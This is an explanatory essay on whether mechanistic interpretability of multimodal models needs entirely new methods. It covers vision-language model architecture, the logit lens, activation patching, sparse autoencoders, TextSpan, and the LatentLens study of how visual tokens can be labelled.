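# Does Interpreting Multimodal Models Require Entirely New Methods?

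## How multimodal models are built, and the tools made for text

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Researchers examine the network's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on a given input), not just its answers. They developed most of their current tools on large language models, which take in and produce text. Many newer models are multimodal, meaning they handle more than one modality, or kind of input or output, such as text, images, audio or robot actions. The most studied are vision-language models (VLMs), which accept an image and a written prompt and, in the usual design, reply in text.

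In February 2025, Lin, Basu and colleagues asked in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* whether researchers can adapt the methods for language models, whether the adapted methods give similar insights, and whether multimodal models work in fundamentally different ways. They also asked, "to analyze multimodal-specific processes like cross-modal interactions, are entirely new methods required?" A cross-modal interaction is the part of an output that depends on the combination of modalities rather than the sum of their separate effects. Their answer was mixed, with moderate adjustments enough for many methods built for text. Judging any answer requires knowing what happens inside a model between the image and the reply.

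### From a photograph to an answer

Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight VLM from Google, uses the most common design. When it receives a photograph of a goldfinch and the question "What bird is this?", a vision encoder processes the image. An adapter, which is a small trained network, then maps the encoder's outputs into the input space of a language model, which writes the answer.

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe how the model processes the photograph. It resizes the image to 896 × 896 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, giving a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches. Each patch holds 588 numbers (three colour values per pixel), which a linear map turns into one vector. The vectors then pass through the vision encoder, a transformer called SigLIP with about 400 million parameters. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025),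 SigLIP was trained with a variation of the loss used for CLIP, an image-text model described below.

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It compares each position's query vector with the key vectors of other positions, and the resulting weights determine how much the position receives from each of them. The second, a small feed-forward network (MLP), processes each position separately. In the vision encoder, every patch can attend to every other patch. The encoder's output vector for a patch on the goldfinch's wing may therefore carry information about the beak, the branch or the sky, so it is unsafe to treat it as a record of only that patch's 14 × 14 pixels.

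The next component is the adapter, which *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes as two steps in Gemma 3. Average pooling shrinks the 64 × 64 grid to 16 × 16, and a linear projection maps each of the 256 remaining vectors to the width of the language model, which is 2,560 numbers in the 4B version. The resulting 256 vectors are the visual tokens. For the question, a tokenizer splits the text into words and word pieces, and each piece is matched to one row of a table of learned vectors. Text tokens therefore enter the language model as vectors from a finite list, while a visual token can be any point in the same space.

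How the adapter learns matters for interpretation too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced LLaVA, a VLM that recurs throughout the interpretability literature. Its first adapter was a single matrix $W$:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

where $Z_v$ stands for the encoder's outputs and $H_v$ for the visual tokens. In the later LLaVA-1.5, as *X-LLaVA* (2024) sets out, 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers become 576 vectors of 5,120. Liu and colleagues trained the original in two stages. On 595,000 image-caption pairs they changed only $W$ and kept the encoder and the language model fixed; on 158,000 instruction examples they then updated $W$ and the language model together. The loss counted only the words of the answer. Nothing in that objective directly rewards a visual token for resembling the vector of the word "goldfinch". It has to lead the language model to the right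 reply, and it may do so from a region of the space that no word occupies.

The visual tokens and the text tokens now form one sequence, and the language model, a transformer decoder, applies the same weights to all of it. At each position runs a residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) writes the update at layer $l$ as

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{Attn}^l(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

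Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the final vector is the starting vector plus the outputs of all later components. Researchers can therefore split an output into each component's contribution, and many tools built for text depend on this. The same equations hold at visual and text positions.

Language models normally apply a causal mask, which stops a position from attending to anything after it. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) gives the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ as

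$$s_{ij} = \begin{cases} q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d} & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $q_i$ is the query, $k_j$ the key and $d$ their length. A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero. The mask suits text, where later words do not exist yet during generation. Patches have no such order, and under a causal mask the top left corner of a photograph can never receive information from the bottom right. The 2025 paper lifts the mask whenever $i$ and $j$ are both visual tokens, which makes attention among them bidirectional. Gemma 3 also uses bidirectional attention over image tokens. In the typical VLM that *STAR* (2025) describes, the decoder keeps the causal mask throughout.

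After 34 layers, the model multiplies the residual stream at the last position of the prompt by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model turns these scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. The visual tokens stay at their own positions, so whatever the photograph contributes to the word "goldfinch" has to reach the answer's position through attention, either directly or through other tokens.

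Newer models partly depart from this route. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer MLP that compresses each 2 × 2 block of encoder features into one visual token. Qwen3-VL also uses a scheme called DeepStack, which takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the residual stream at the first three layers of the language model, so some image information enters the language model after its input. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the Granite models use a variant of this scheme. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) presents a 12-billion-parameter model with no vision encoder. One matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters maps patches of 48 × 48 pixels directly into the language model, whose own layers must do the remaining visual processing.

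### Other designs

CLIP and similar models are contrastive dual encoders. One transformer encodes an image, another encodes a text, and each projects its result into a shared space. The similarity of the two vectors measures how well the image and text match. Training raises the similarity between an image and its own caption and lowers it for mismatched pairs. Given the goldfinch image and a list of candidate captions, CLIP returns a score for each caption. It does not generate text and has no unembedding matrix, and the two modalities are combined only in the final comparison. Lin and colleagues list retrieval and the classification of images into categories without extra training as the main uses. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder as its vision encoder.

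Text-to-image diffusion models work in the opposite direction. They learn to predict the noise added to training images, then generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. A text encoder, often CLIP's, turns the prompt into vectors, which the denoising network uses through cross-attention, with queries from the image and keys and values from the text. Early versions of Stable Diffusion denoise with a convolutional network (a U-Net), while Stable Diffusion 3 uses a transformer. Because generating a single picture takes many passes through the same network, each activation has a time step as well as a layer and a position.

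Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take camera images and an instruction and output robot actions. Some express movements as discrete tokens, which a language model can output like words. Others produce continuous values. Grant, Zhao and Wang compared three of these in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. π0.5 (3 billion parameters) turns noise into an action by flow matching, a relative of diffusion. OpenVLA-OFT (7 billion) predicts the values directly. ACT (80 million) is built around a variational autoencoder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* names seven properties of text transformers that tools built for text assume and that VLAs may lack.

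Most published evidence concerns images. All three model families in the survey by Lin and colleagues pair images with text, and there is much less work on audio. One exception is *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026), which examines how representations of speech change across the early layers of Gemma 4 12B and a second encoder-free model, Inkling-Small. In both, the representations first capture low-level acoustics, then sequences of speech sounds, then words, and finally the meaning of the sentence. Claims about "multimodal models" in this literature are usually about images and text, and extending them to sound or movement requires separate evidence.

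### What each tool takes in, returns and assumes

Part of the gap between text and other modalities is in software. Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* that most general interpretability toolkits support only text transformers or only vision transformers, and that extending TransformerLens, a standard toolkit for language models, to VLMs takes substantial engineering. They released VLM-Lens, a toolkit that extracts activations from 16 families of VLM. Such software removes a practical obstacle, but whether a method's assumptions still hold for VLMs depends on the method.

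A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label, such as "yellow bird" or "other bird", from a model's activations at one layer. Researchers then measure its accuracy on inputs it was not trained on. The method assumes that someone can label the property of interest and that an easy read-out is a fair sign that the information is available. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* stresses that probing does not establish that the model uses the information. A probe can also succeed by memorising, so researchers often train a control probe on shuffled labels. Sheta and colleagues did this for eight VLMs, using two-layer rather than strictly linear probes, on questions about the colour, shape, size, material and number of simple objects. Probes on Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM-o came close to perfect accuracy in many categories, but probes on LLaVA-1.5-7B did only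 slightly better than the control. The researchers averaged the activations over all input tokens, so their results do not show whether the information was at the image positions or the text positions.

The logit lens needs no training. It multiplies one residual-stream vector $x$, from any layer and position, by the unembedding matrix and ranks the vocabulary by the resulting scores, as *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) explains. At the last position of the goldfinch prompt, the lens can show "bird" ranked first at a middle layer and "goldfinch" a few layers later. The ranking is meaningful only if intermediate layers encode information in roughly the same coordinates as the final layer and the vocabulary contains a token for what the vector represents. Results at visual positions call for extra caution because LLaVA's image training never scored the model's predictions there, so the unembedding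 matrix was not directly trained to fit those vectors.

Activation patching is a causal test. It takes two inputs, a place in the model and a measure of the output. One input might be the goldfinch photograph and the other a counterfactual input, here the same scene with a bullfinch. The researcher runs both and stores the activations, then runs the bullfinch photograph again while overwriting one activation with its counterpart from the goldfinch run. If $m$ is the logit of "goldfinch" minus the logit of "bullfinch", a common score for the effect is

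$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{bullfinch}}}{m_{\text{goldfinch}} - m_{\text{bullfinch}}}$$

A score of zero means the overwritten activation made no difference, and a score of one means it fully restored the goldfinch answer. A high score indicates that the activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Patching from the bullfinch run into the goldfinch run tests whether the activation is necessary. Some researchers make the second input by adding random noise to the first, which is easier but can push the model into states it never otherwise enters. The method assumes that the two inputs differ only in the relevant respect and that their activations correspond position by position. In text, a writer can replace one word and leave the others alone, but replacing the bird in an image changes many patches, and after the encoder's bidirectional attention it may change every visual token.

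A sparse autoencoder (SAE) addresses a different difficulty. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and a widely held explanation is that the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. An SAE takes in a large collection of activations from one place in the model and learns to rewrite each of them as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

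$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training makes $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while a penalty, or a rule that keeps only the largest entries, holds most of $z$ at zero. The directions are the features, and researchers name each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. The approach depends on activations being sparse sums of meaningful directions, and on the training data covering the inputs under study. Lin and colleagues list known faults even on text, including features that split into narrower ones and features that absorb others.

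A transcoder uses the same two equations as an SAE but has a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to reproduce that layer's output, so it approximates a step of the computation, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single state. Yang and colleagues trained one for each MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B on plain text, captioned images and image questions, allowing 48 active features at a time. The approximation is never exact, so they keep the difference between the true output and the transcoder's output as an explicit error term. If that term is large, the features leave much of the layer's computation unexplained.

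An attribution graph joins these features together for one particular input. It takes in the prompt and a model whose MLP layers have transcoders in their place. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the output logits. In the version that Yang and colleagues adapted for VLMs, the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

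where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how strongly a change in the source would affect the input to the target. The calculation freezes the attention pattern and the other nonlinear steps at the values they take on this prompt. The model then behaves linearly around the prompt, and the incoming contributions add up to the target's input. The price is that the graph shows what passed along an attention link and leaves open why the link formed. For a VLM that omission is a serious one, since the image reaches the answer only through attention: a graph might trace "goldfinch" back to a visual token on the wing without explaining how the model came to select that token.

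### How vision transformers differ from language transformers

In 2024 Sonia Joseph released Prisma, a library based on TransformerLens that brings interpretability methods used on language models to vision transformers and CLIP. In the accompanying post, *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Joseph answers "yes and no" to whether work on multimodal models really differs from work on language models. Many techniques carry over because both kinds of model are transformers, but the post also lists differences.

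- Attention runs in both directions. Patches have no before and after, it can be unclear which way information flows, and some text-built techniques break. An example is the induction head, an attention head in language models that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. The definition relies on order, and an equivalent in vision would need a new one.
- A class token takes the place of next-token prediction. This extra learned vector joins the sequence at the start, gathers information from all patches, and feeds a classifier at the end.
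- There is no canonical dictionary. A language model comes with a fixed vocabulary, but a yellow patch on a goldfinch could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal".
- Patch size is an additional design choice, and vision transformers come with a wider range of training objectives, which may produce different internal structure.

In Joseph's early experiments, activation patching worked without much change. On an image with a cat and a dog, patching the class token in one attention head (layer 11, head 4) switched the prediction from tabby cat to Border collie. The logit lens needed a substitute vocabulary, so Joseph used the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Applied to single image patches, the lens labelled the cat's patches as cat and the patches of the toilet it sat in as toilet, although the network's training had never required it to locate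 objects. It also labelled the middle of a green apple as a bagel. These demonstrations used a handful of images, and Joseph presents them as preliminary. Joseph expected diffusion models to require a larger conceptual leap, mainly because they denoise repeatedly.

The list describes stand-alone vision transformers, and only part of it applies to an adapter-type VLM. Its language model predicts the next token and has an unembedding matrix, and in many designs the causal mask applies to the whole sequence. The missing dictionary is still a problem because the visual tokens that enter the language model are not in its vocabulary.

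## What would count as an entirely new method

Joseph's version of the logit lens for vision transformers replaces the vocabulary with the 1,000 ImageNet categories. One could call this a new method or the logit lens with a different word list. Lin and colleagues ask whether multimodal models require "entirely new methods" but don't specify how much a method must change to count as entirely new, and the answer depends partly on that threshold.

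### Four degrees of change

The scale below ranks methods by how much researchers have to replace in a tool built for text before its output is reliable on a multimodal model. The scale does not come from the literature.

1. The tool stays unchanged. A researcher multiplies the residual stream at the last position of the goldfinch prompt by the VLM's own unembedding matrix, exactly as in a text-only model. Rewriting a software library so that it accepts images also belongs here, because the calculation is the same.
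2. The tool gets new data or new reference vectors. Activation patching on images needs a second image that differs from the first in the right respect. Rudman, in *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk at MIT, attributes the lack of work on multimodal models to a shortage of good ways to corrupt images, and presents a scheme called NOTICE that supplies them. Joseph's ImageNet categories are another example, as is LatentLens, which compares visual tokens with a different set of text vectors.
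3. The researcher has to define a new unit or quantity. To find out when a diffusion model settles the colour of a bird, one has to measure at each denoising step, and a text transformer has no such unit. Measures of cross-modal interaction also fall here.
4. The procedure has no counterpart in work on text. A candidate is TextSpan, which uses CLIP's text encoder to describe the parts of its image encoder.

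Only the last of these is "entirely new." Someone who also counts a new quantity as a new method will answer "yes" to the survey's question more often, given the same evidence.

TextSpan, an algorithm Gandelsman and colleagues published in 2024, produces a short list of phrases that describe what an attention head in CLIP's image encoder responds to. As Joseph explains in a later post, *Bridging the VLM and Mech Interp Communities for Multimodal Interpretability*, the algorithm stores the head's outputs, then picks texts from a prepared bank one at a time so that their embeddings account for as much of the variation in those outputs as possible. Nobody has to label the head by hand, because CLIP's training places images and texts in one space.

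Joseph notes that this use of a shared space is not prominent in work on language models, but its novelty is disputable. The post compares TextSpan to principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, with a text attached to each axis. The logit lens also interprets an internal vector by comparing it with directions that represent words. Joseph would like researchers to try TextSpan on language models. If it worked, a procedure from multimodal research would have a counterpart in text, and its place on the scale would change.

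A new procedure shows that multimodal models require new methods only if smaller changes to existing methods have failed at the same task. A surprising finding is not evidence of a new method either, since existing methods can produce one. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to look for stored facts in language models, and it pointed to the MLPs in the middle layers. Basu and colleagues extended causal tracing to text-to-image models in 2023. Lin and colleagues report that Basu's team found no single location in the denoising network for visual attributes such as artistic style, while in the text encoder only the first self-attention layer had a causal role. The two groups got very different results with much the same method.

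### Three ways a tool can miss something

A plausible but wrong reading is the hardest failure to notice. A lens with 1,000 categories always ranks one of them first, whether or not any fits. In a photograph of children with a lion, Joseph's lens labelled the children "abaya", a kind of robe. Joseph suspects that the children's ethnicity played a part and blames the small vocabulary. In another image, read layer by layer, the same network seemed to classify a cat as a dog just before layer 9 and as a cat only before layer 10. The network may have revised its classification, or the lens may read the earlier layer badly. When a commenter remarked on the lens's poor results at early layers, Joseph answered that the layers may not share the same axes and that the early readings may be misleading. Joseph recommended checking them with the tuned lens, which trains a small translator for each layer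 and also comes from work on language models.

Automatic labelling of features can go wrong in the same way. Joseph's later post describes a project called Mindreader, in which researchers showed GPT-4 images with a heat map over the patches that activated a given unit. In some pictures of frogs, the active patches were on the leaves, but GPT-4 kept identifying the frogs as the highlighted area. When the researchers masked the frogs, GPT-4 often had too little context to interpret the rest of the image.

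A tool can also give readings that are correct but incomplete. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) identifies the language-model features that an adapter uses to represent visual information. The language model's middle-to-late layers align better with the vision encoder's outputs than its early layers. A researcher who applied the same features only at the early layers would probably recover little of the image, even though later layers use it.

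However, a probe may find nothing either because the method failed or because the information is absent. Rudman also reports that the vision encoders of multimodal models place geometrically dissimilar shapes in the same region of their representation space. If the encoder doesn't pass on the number of sides, a probe in the language model that fails to find it has worked correctly.

Finally, some questions cannot be expressed with a given tool. The logit lens gives its results in words, so it cannot report a texture or an arrangement of parts that the vocabulary has no word for. Searching for induction heads among patches runs into a similar problem because patches have no order. Joseph found a related limit when testing a label for a feature in a small CLIP model. The feature responded to pictures of ships, and GPT-4o labelled it "image of a ship". A diffusion model then generated images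 from that phrase, but they did not look like the ones that had activated the feature. The label was accurate but left out visual detail that ordinary words do not capture.

These failures need different fixes. A second tool may catch a wrong reading, and better data or reference vectors may add detail to a thin one. Neither fix helps when a tool cannot express the question, so these cases are the best evidence that a new quantity or procedure is needed.

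### The argument for new methods

The argument has four premises:

1. Text-built tools rely on certain properties of text transformers, such as a finite vocabulary and a fixed order of positions.
2. Multimodal models lack some of these properties.
3. Where a property is missing, the tool's output loses its meaning.
4. No modest repair restores the meaning.

If all four hold for a particular tool and model, anyone who wants to answer that tool's question about that model needs something new.

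Researchers can test whether a tool relies on a property by changing that property and keeping everything else fixed. One such experiment, which Joseph lists among the field's open problems, is to give a vision transformer the one-way attention of a language model and see whether the lens's patch-by-patch readings change. If they stay the same, the direction of attention did not matter to the lens. The model would have to be trained with the one-way mask from the start, since adding it afterwards could damage the network and spoil the comparison.

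Checking whether a model lacks a property mostly means reading its architecture, and the answer varies by design. A VLM's language model still has the vocabulary that a stand-alone vision transformer lacks, while VLAs may lack all seven properties in the *Hitchhiker's Guide*.

The third premise is more doubtful than it looks. Joseph's vision transformer has no dictionary for its patches, so by this premise the lens should have produced nonsense on them. Yet its labels distinguished the cat from the toilet, despite errors such as the bagel. A missing property is therefore a reason to suspect the output, but researchers still need to check it against known answers to find out whether it has lost its meaning. Joseph's post points to one source of known answers, a set of ImageNet images in which Rob Graham made a mask for every object using SAM, a model that outlines objects. Researchers can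 use such masks to count how often the lens labels a patch correctly, rather than judge from a few striking pictures.

The claim that no modest repair will work is the hardest to support, because when one repair fails, another might still work. A fair test would try repairs in order of size and score each against the same known answers. One success would refute the claim for that tool and model. Gaps in the literature are weak evidence that no such repair exists. In February 2025, Lin and colleagues called extracting task-specific circuits an open problem in multimodal models. By 2026, Yang and colleagues had built attribution graphs, a closely related tool, for Gemma 3 4B. They used transcoders trained on images as well as text, so they applied an existing method to new data.

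### The argument against

The opposing argument starts from the fact that a VLM still generates its answer with a transformer decoder, which applies the same weights to visual and text tokens. Interventions also do not depend on what an activation represents, since a researcher can overwrite a vector and record the change in the output without knowing whether the vector encodes a wing, a word or a bird call.

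The point about the decoder does not apply to the vision encoder, to CLIP or to a diffusion model built on a U-Net. Even within the decoder, the same weights may process text and images differently, since one matrix can have very different effects on vectors from different regions of activation space. The natural test is to present the same concept as a word and as a picture, run the same tool on both, and compare the components it finds.

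Researchers can overwrite any activation, but they still need a suitable second input to interpret the result, and Rudman complains that they lacked good ways to make one from an image. One can test how much this matters by corrupting the same image in several reasonable ways and comparing the patching results. If the results agree, the method carries over and needs only new data. If the important components differ with each corruption, being able to overwrite any activation is of little use.

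Both arguments can be right because they apply to different tools. The logit lens and feature labelling describe what an activation represents using a vocabulary or a set of examples, which may not fit images. Researchers can use patching to test how an activation affects the model's output without first deciding what it represents.

### The exchange under the Prisma post

Readers had debated a version of this dispute in the comments on Joseph's March 2024 Prisma post. One commenter thought working on several modalities was a reasonable way to diversify research but objected to calling it "crucial". In the commenter's view, mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain, so basic feasibility was the main obstacle. The commenter compared Joseph's position to insisting that research on building fusion power plants must not be limited to plants in the United States,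 when nobody can build one anywhere. The commenter also asked why methods that solve the problem for language would fail on vision, and thought a quick check for extra obstacles would be sensible but saw no reason to expect any.

Another reason to study images now, according to a second commenter, is that some general insights may be easier to find there. This is partly because image models that do impressive things are much smaller than comparable language models, and the correct output is known for some of them. An image autoencoder should reproduce its input, so a researcher can check every pixel, whereas nobody knows the ideal logits for a language model.

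The same commenter's other reason is that language comes already divided into familiar concepts, which may hold interpretability back. Circuit researchers pick an existing concept, such as the indirect object of a sentence, and look for the components that handle it. Researchers who train SAEs tend to call a feature interpretable when it matches a known concept. The commenter expected much of what language models compute to fit no existing concept, and coined the word "frobnoloid" for a category that is useful to a model but that people have never named. On this view, images probably involve a larger share of frobnoloids, because people have never sorted what they see into concepts as thoroughly as they have language.

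Joseph mostly agreed with the first commenter and said the objection might change how the project was presented. In reply to the second, Joseph proposed that other modalities could be more general than language, roughly as abstract algebra is more general than algebra. Joseph argued that language is a layer on top of perception and that English is just one way of dividing up the world. As an example, Joseph contrasted CLIP with DINO, a vision model that learns from images without text and may therefore organise them in ways that are harder to put into words. Joseph described these ideas as intuitions still to be formalised.

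The exchange included no measurements, so it can only suggest what to look for. Tools that give their results in words partly answer the first commenter's question, because they could work tolerably on text and still miss much of an image. The second commenter's argument is not specific to multimodal models. If language models also rely on many unnamed concepts, text-built tools miss them in text as well, and a method for finding them would be new for both. To test this, researchers could take features with similar effects on the output and compare the share that people can name in text and in images. A much higher share of unnameable features in images would point to a problem specific to vision, while similar shares would mean that the problem lies with interpretability in general.

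### The survey's double answer

Lin and colleagues conclude that researchers can extend methods for language models with moderate adjustments, particularly when they treat visual and textual inputs similarly, but that interpreting visual embeddings in terms people understand requires new dedicated methods. They add that the core principles of existing methods carry over without complex modification, but meaningful insights often need carefully tailored adaptations. Their survey contains no experiments, which they attribute to the lack of unified benchmarks, so both conclusions rest on a reading of separate studies that used different models and tests.

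One chapter of the survey covers methods "designed and applied only for multimodal foundation models". They fall into five groups, each related to an older method.

| Group in the survey | What an example does | Older relative |
|---|---|---|
| Text explanations of embeddings | TextSpan describes CLIP's attention heads in phrases | The logit lens, which also matches vectors with words |
| Network dissection | Names a neuron after the labelled image concept that its activations match | The same method on image-only networks |
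| Cross-attention analysis | Links each word of a prompt to regions of the generated picture | Attention maps in text transformers |
| Training data attribution | Estimates which training examples shaped a generated picture | The same kind of estimate for image classifiers |
| Feature visualisation | Grad-CAM marks the image regions behind a prediction | Heat maps for image classifiers |

Network dissection and Grad-CAM do not meet the survey's own definition. Bau and colleagues introduced network dissection in 2017 to study deep visual representations, and Lin and colleagues describe it as effective for convolutional vision models. Grad-CAM, also from 2017, follows gradients back from a target such as the class "dog" and turns them into a heat map over the image. It also works on captioning models, where the target is a sequence of words, but it does not need a second modality. Lin and colleagues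 partly acknowledge this in their chapter summary, where they write that researchers had adapted existing techniques for vision models in data attribution and feature visualisation.

Some of the listed methods are not specific to images. In 2008 Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko scored an input feature by leaving it out and measuring the change in the predicted probability, which works for words as well as pixels. The explanation model that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016 scores image patches or words.

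A method can therefore be missing from the tools built for text models without being new. The survey's list is good evidence that researchers need more than those tools to answer their questions about multimodal models, but much weaker evidence that they have to invent new ones, because several of the missing tools already existed in vision research.

A few entries go further. TracIn, which estimates the influence of training examples, can exaggerate the influence of some of them in diffusion models because gradients differ in size between denoising steps. Diffusion-ReTrac corrects this by normalising the contributions, a fix specific to models that work in steps. Lyu and colleagues (2022) separate each modality's contribution from the interaction between modalities, then score both with Ribeiro's method. The scoring method is old, but dividing by modality is meaningless in a text-only model,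 so the quantity they measure counts as new.

TextSpan and related methods remain the main support for the claim that visual embeddings need dedicated methods. Many of them depend on CLIP's shared image-text space or on a learned mapping into it. Lin and colleagues add that such methods have mostly dealt with simple concepts, such as colour and location, and that it is unclear whether they can handle abstract ones, such as physical laws. VLMs that answer questions about a photograph differ because they include a language model with its own vocabulary. Whether their visual tokens also need a dedicated method depends on how well the logit lens and its variants can interpret them.

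## Reading what a visual token represents

The logit lens and its variants are hard to evaluate on visual tokens, because a visual token has no correct word. At a text position, a researcher can compare a lens's output with the current word and the next one. Neither comparison is possible for a visual token, because it is not in the vocabulary and LLaVA was not trained to make predictions at its position.

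Even with the photograph to check against, a visual token can have several reasonable labels. The yellow patch on Joseph's goldfinch could be "yellow", "wing" or "bird". Joseph attributes this ambiguity partly to levels of detail and partly to culture and the imprecision of language. The vision encoder adds to it by mixing information between patches, and any text before the image in the prompt can add to it too. Researchers must therefore decide which words to accept before they can report that a lens works on visual tokens, and the published percentages depend heavily on that decision.

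### Three lenses, one calculation

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, treat three ways of labelling a visual token as versions of one calculation. Let $h$ be the residual-stream vector at the token's position after some layer. The researcher prepares a list of descriptions, each with a reference vector of the same dimension as $h$, and scores every reference vector against $h$. The descriptions with the highest scores become the labels. Only the reference vectors and the scoring rule vary:

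$$\begin{aligned}
\text{embedding lens:} \quad & s_j = \cos(h, e_j) \\
\text{logit lens:} \quad & s_j = h \cdot u_j \\
\text{LatentLens:} \quad & s_{j,t}^{(m)} = \cos\big(h, r_{j,t}^{(m)}\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $e_j$ is the input embedding of vocabulary item $j$, and $u_j$ is its row in the unembedding matrix. The cosine, $\cos(a,b) = a \cdot b / (\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert)$, measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths.

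To obtain $r_{j,t}^{(m)}$, the researcher runs sentence $j$ through the language model and stores the residual stream at token $t$ after layer $m$. These vectors depend on context, so "bank" has a different vector in a sentence about a river than in one about a loan, even though it has a single row in the embedding table. Layer $m$ can differ from the layer $h$ comes from, so LatentLens can match a visual token at the input with a text vector from halfway through the model. It returns the matching word and its sentence.

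An invented case in two dimensions shows how the reference vectors can change the label. Suppose a patch shows a clock on a tower and $h = (3, 4)$. The unembedding matrix has the row $(0, 2)$ for "the" and $(2, 0)$ for "clock". The logit lens computes

$$3 \cdot 0 + 4 \cdot 2 = 8 \;\text{ for "the"}, \qquad 3 \cdot 2 + 4 \cdot 0 = 6 \;\text{ for "clock"}$$

and returns "the". LatentLens has stored $(3.1, 3.9)$ for "clocks" in a caption about a tower and $(0, 1)$ for "the" in some other caption. Since $h$ has length 5, the cosines are

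$$\frac{24.9}{5 \times 4.98} \approx 1.00 \;\text{ for "clocks"}, \qquad \frac{4}{5 \times 1} = 0.80 \;\text{ for "the"}$$

and LatentLens returns "clocks". The scoring rule makes no difference here. Cosines with the two unembedding rows would be 0.80 for "the" and 0.60 for "clock", so "the" would win again. The label changes because the vector for "clocks" inside a sentence points almost the same way as $h$, while the output row for "clock" does not.

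### Earlier readings of LLaVA

Two studies from 2024 applied the older lenses to LLaVA. In *Understanding Multimodal LLMs*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) asked the model for the colour of an animal in photographs from COCO, a collection of labelled everyday scenes. They located the 20 visual positions that most raised the probability of the predicted colour, then compared the adapter's output at those positions with the embedding table. They measured the match by mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the word's rank, so a word that always comes first scores 1. The right colour scored 0.455 and a random colour 0.013, while the right animal scored 0.076 and a random animal 0.0003. At randomly chosen positions, the right colour and the right animal scored only 0.003 and 0.004. Some visual tokens therefore resemble the right words before the language model has processed them. The 20 positions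 are a favourable sample, though, because Yu and Ananiadou chose them for their effect on the answer.

They also asked the same question with a sentence such as "Dog is brown" in place of the photograph. Eight of the ten attention heads that mattered most to LLaVA's answers with text were also in the top ten with photographs. When the question named a different animal, attention to the key positions fell from 0.768 to 0.279 in Vicuna, the text-only model LLaVA was built from. It fell less for LLaVA's image patches, from 0.807 to 0.564, so the mechanisms for text and images may be less alike than the shared heads suggest.

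Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied the logit lens to LLaVA 1.5 at every visual position and layer. In the late layers, many labels fitted their patches, and some were more specific than an object name. Positions on a patterned sweater gave "cross" and "diam", probably the start of "diamond". The researchers then took 170 COCO photographs with large objects and measured the share of each object's patches where the top-ranked word was the name of its class. In the best layer for each image, this share averaged 23.7%, and that layer was on average layer 25.7 of 33. The same test on Qwen2-VL-2B gave 6.5%. Counting labels like "diam" as misses lowers the average, while choosing the best layer separately for each image raises it.

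In a text model, next-word training pushes each position towards the output row of the next word. Visual tokens don't get this training, so Neo and colleagues were surprised that the lens worked on them at all. They suggest that the language model's way of building predictions, which is to promote vocabulary words layer after layer, may carry over to visual tokens after fine-tuning.

Later work found similar patterns and limits. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the lens gives nothing informative for visual tokens on a plate in LLaVA's early layers, then gives "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the lens often works badly on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL, and attributes this to image information spreading from visual tokens to text tokens. Its remedy is to train the model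 further, using boxes around objects to reward visual tokens for matching the name of the object they show. This gives visual positions the target they lacked, but the improved labels describe the retrained model and may not hold for the original.

These studies left open two explanations for the poor results in early layers. The readable content might not be there yet, or the vocabulary rows might be the wrong vectors to compare it with.

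### What LatentLens found

Krojer and colleagues tested the second explanation on 15 VLMs. They built nine by joining three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) to three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2), training only the adapter, on detailed captions. The other six were released models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. To get reference vectors, they ran 2.99 million descriptions of photograph regions from the Visual Genome dataset through each language model. They stored vectors from eight layers in an index, with at most 20 contexts per vocabulary item. One such index takes about 13 hours to build and 26 gigabytes to store, but a random 1% of it did nearly as well in a test on three models.

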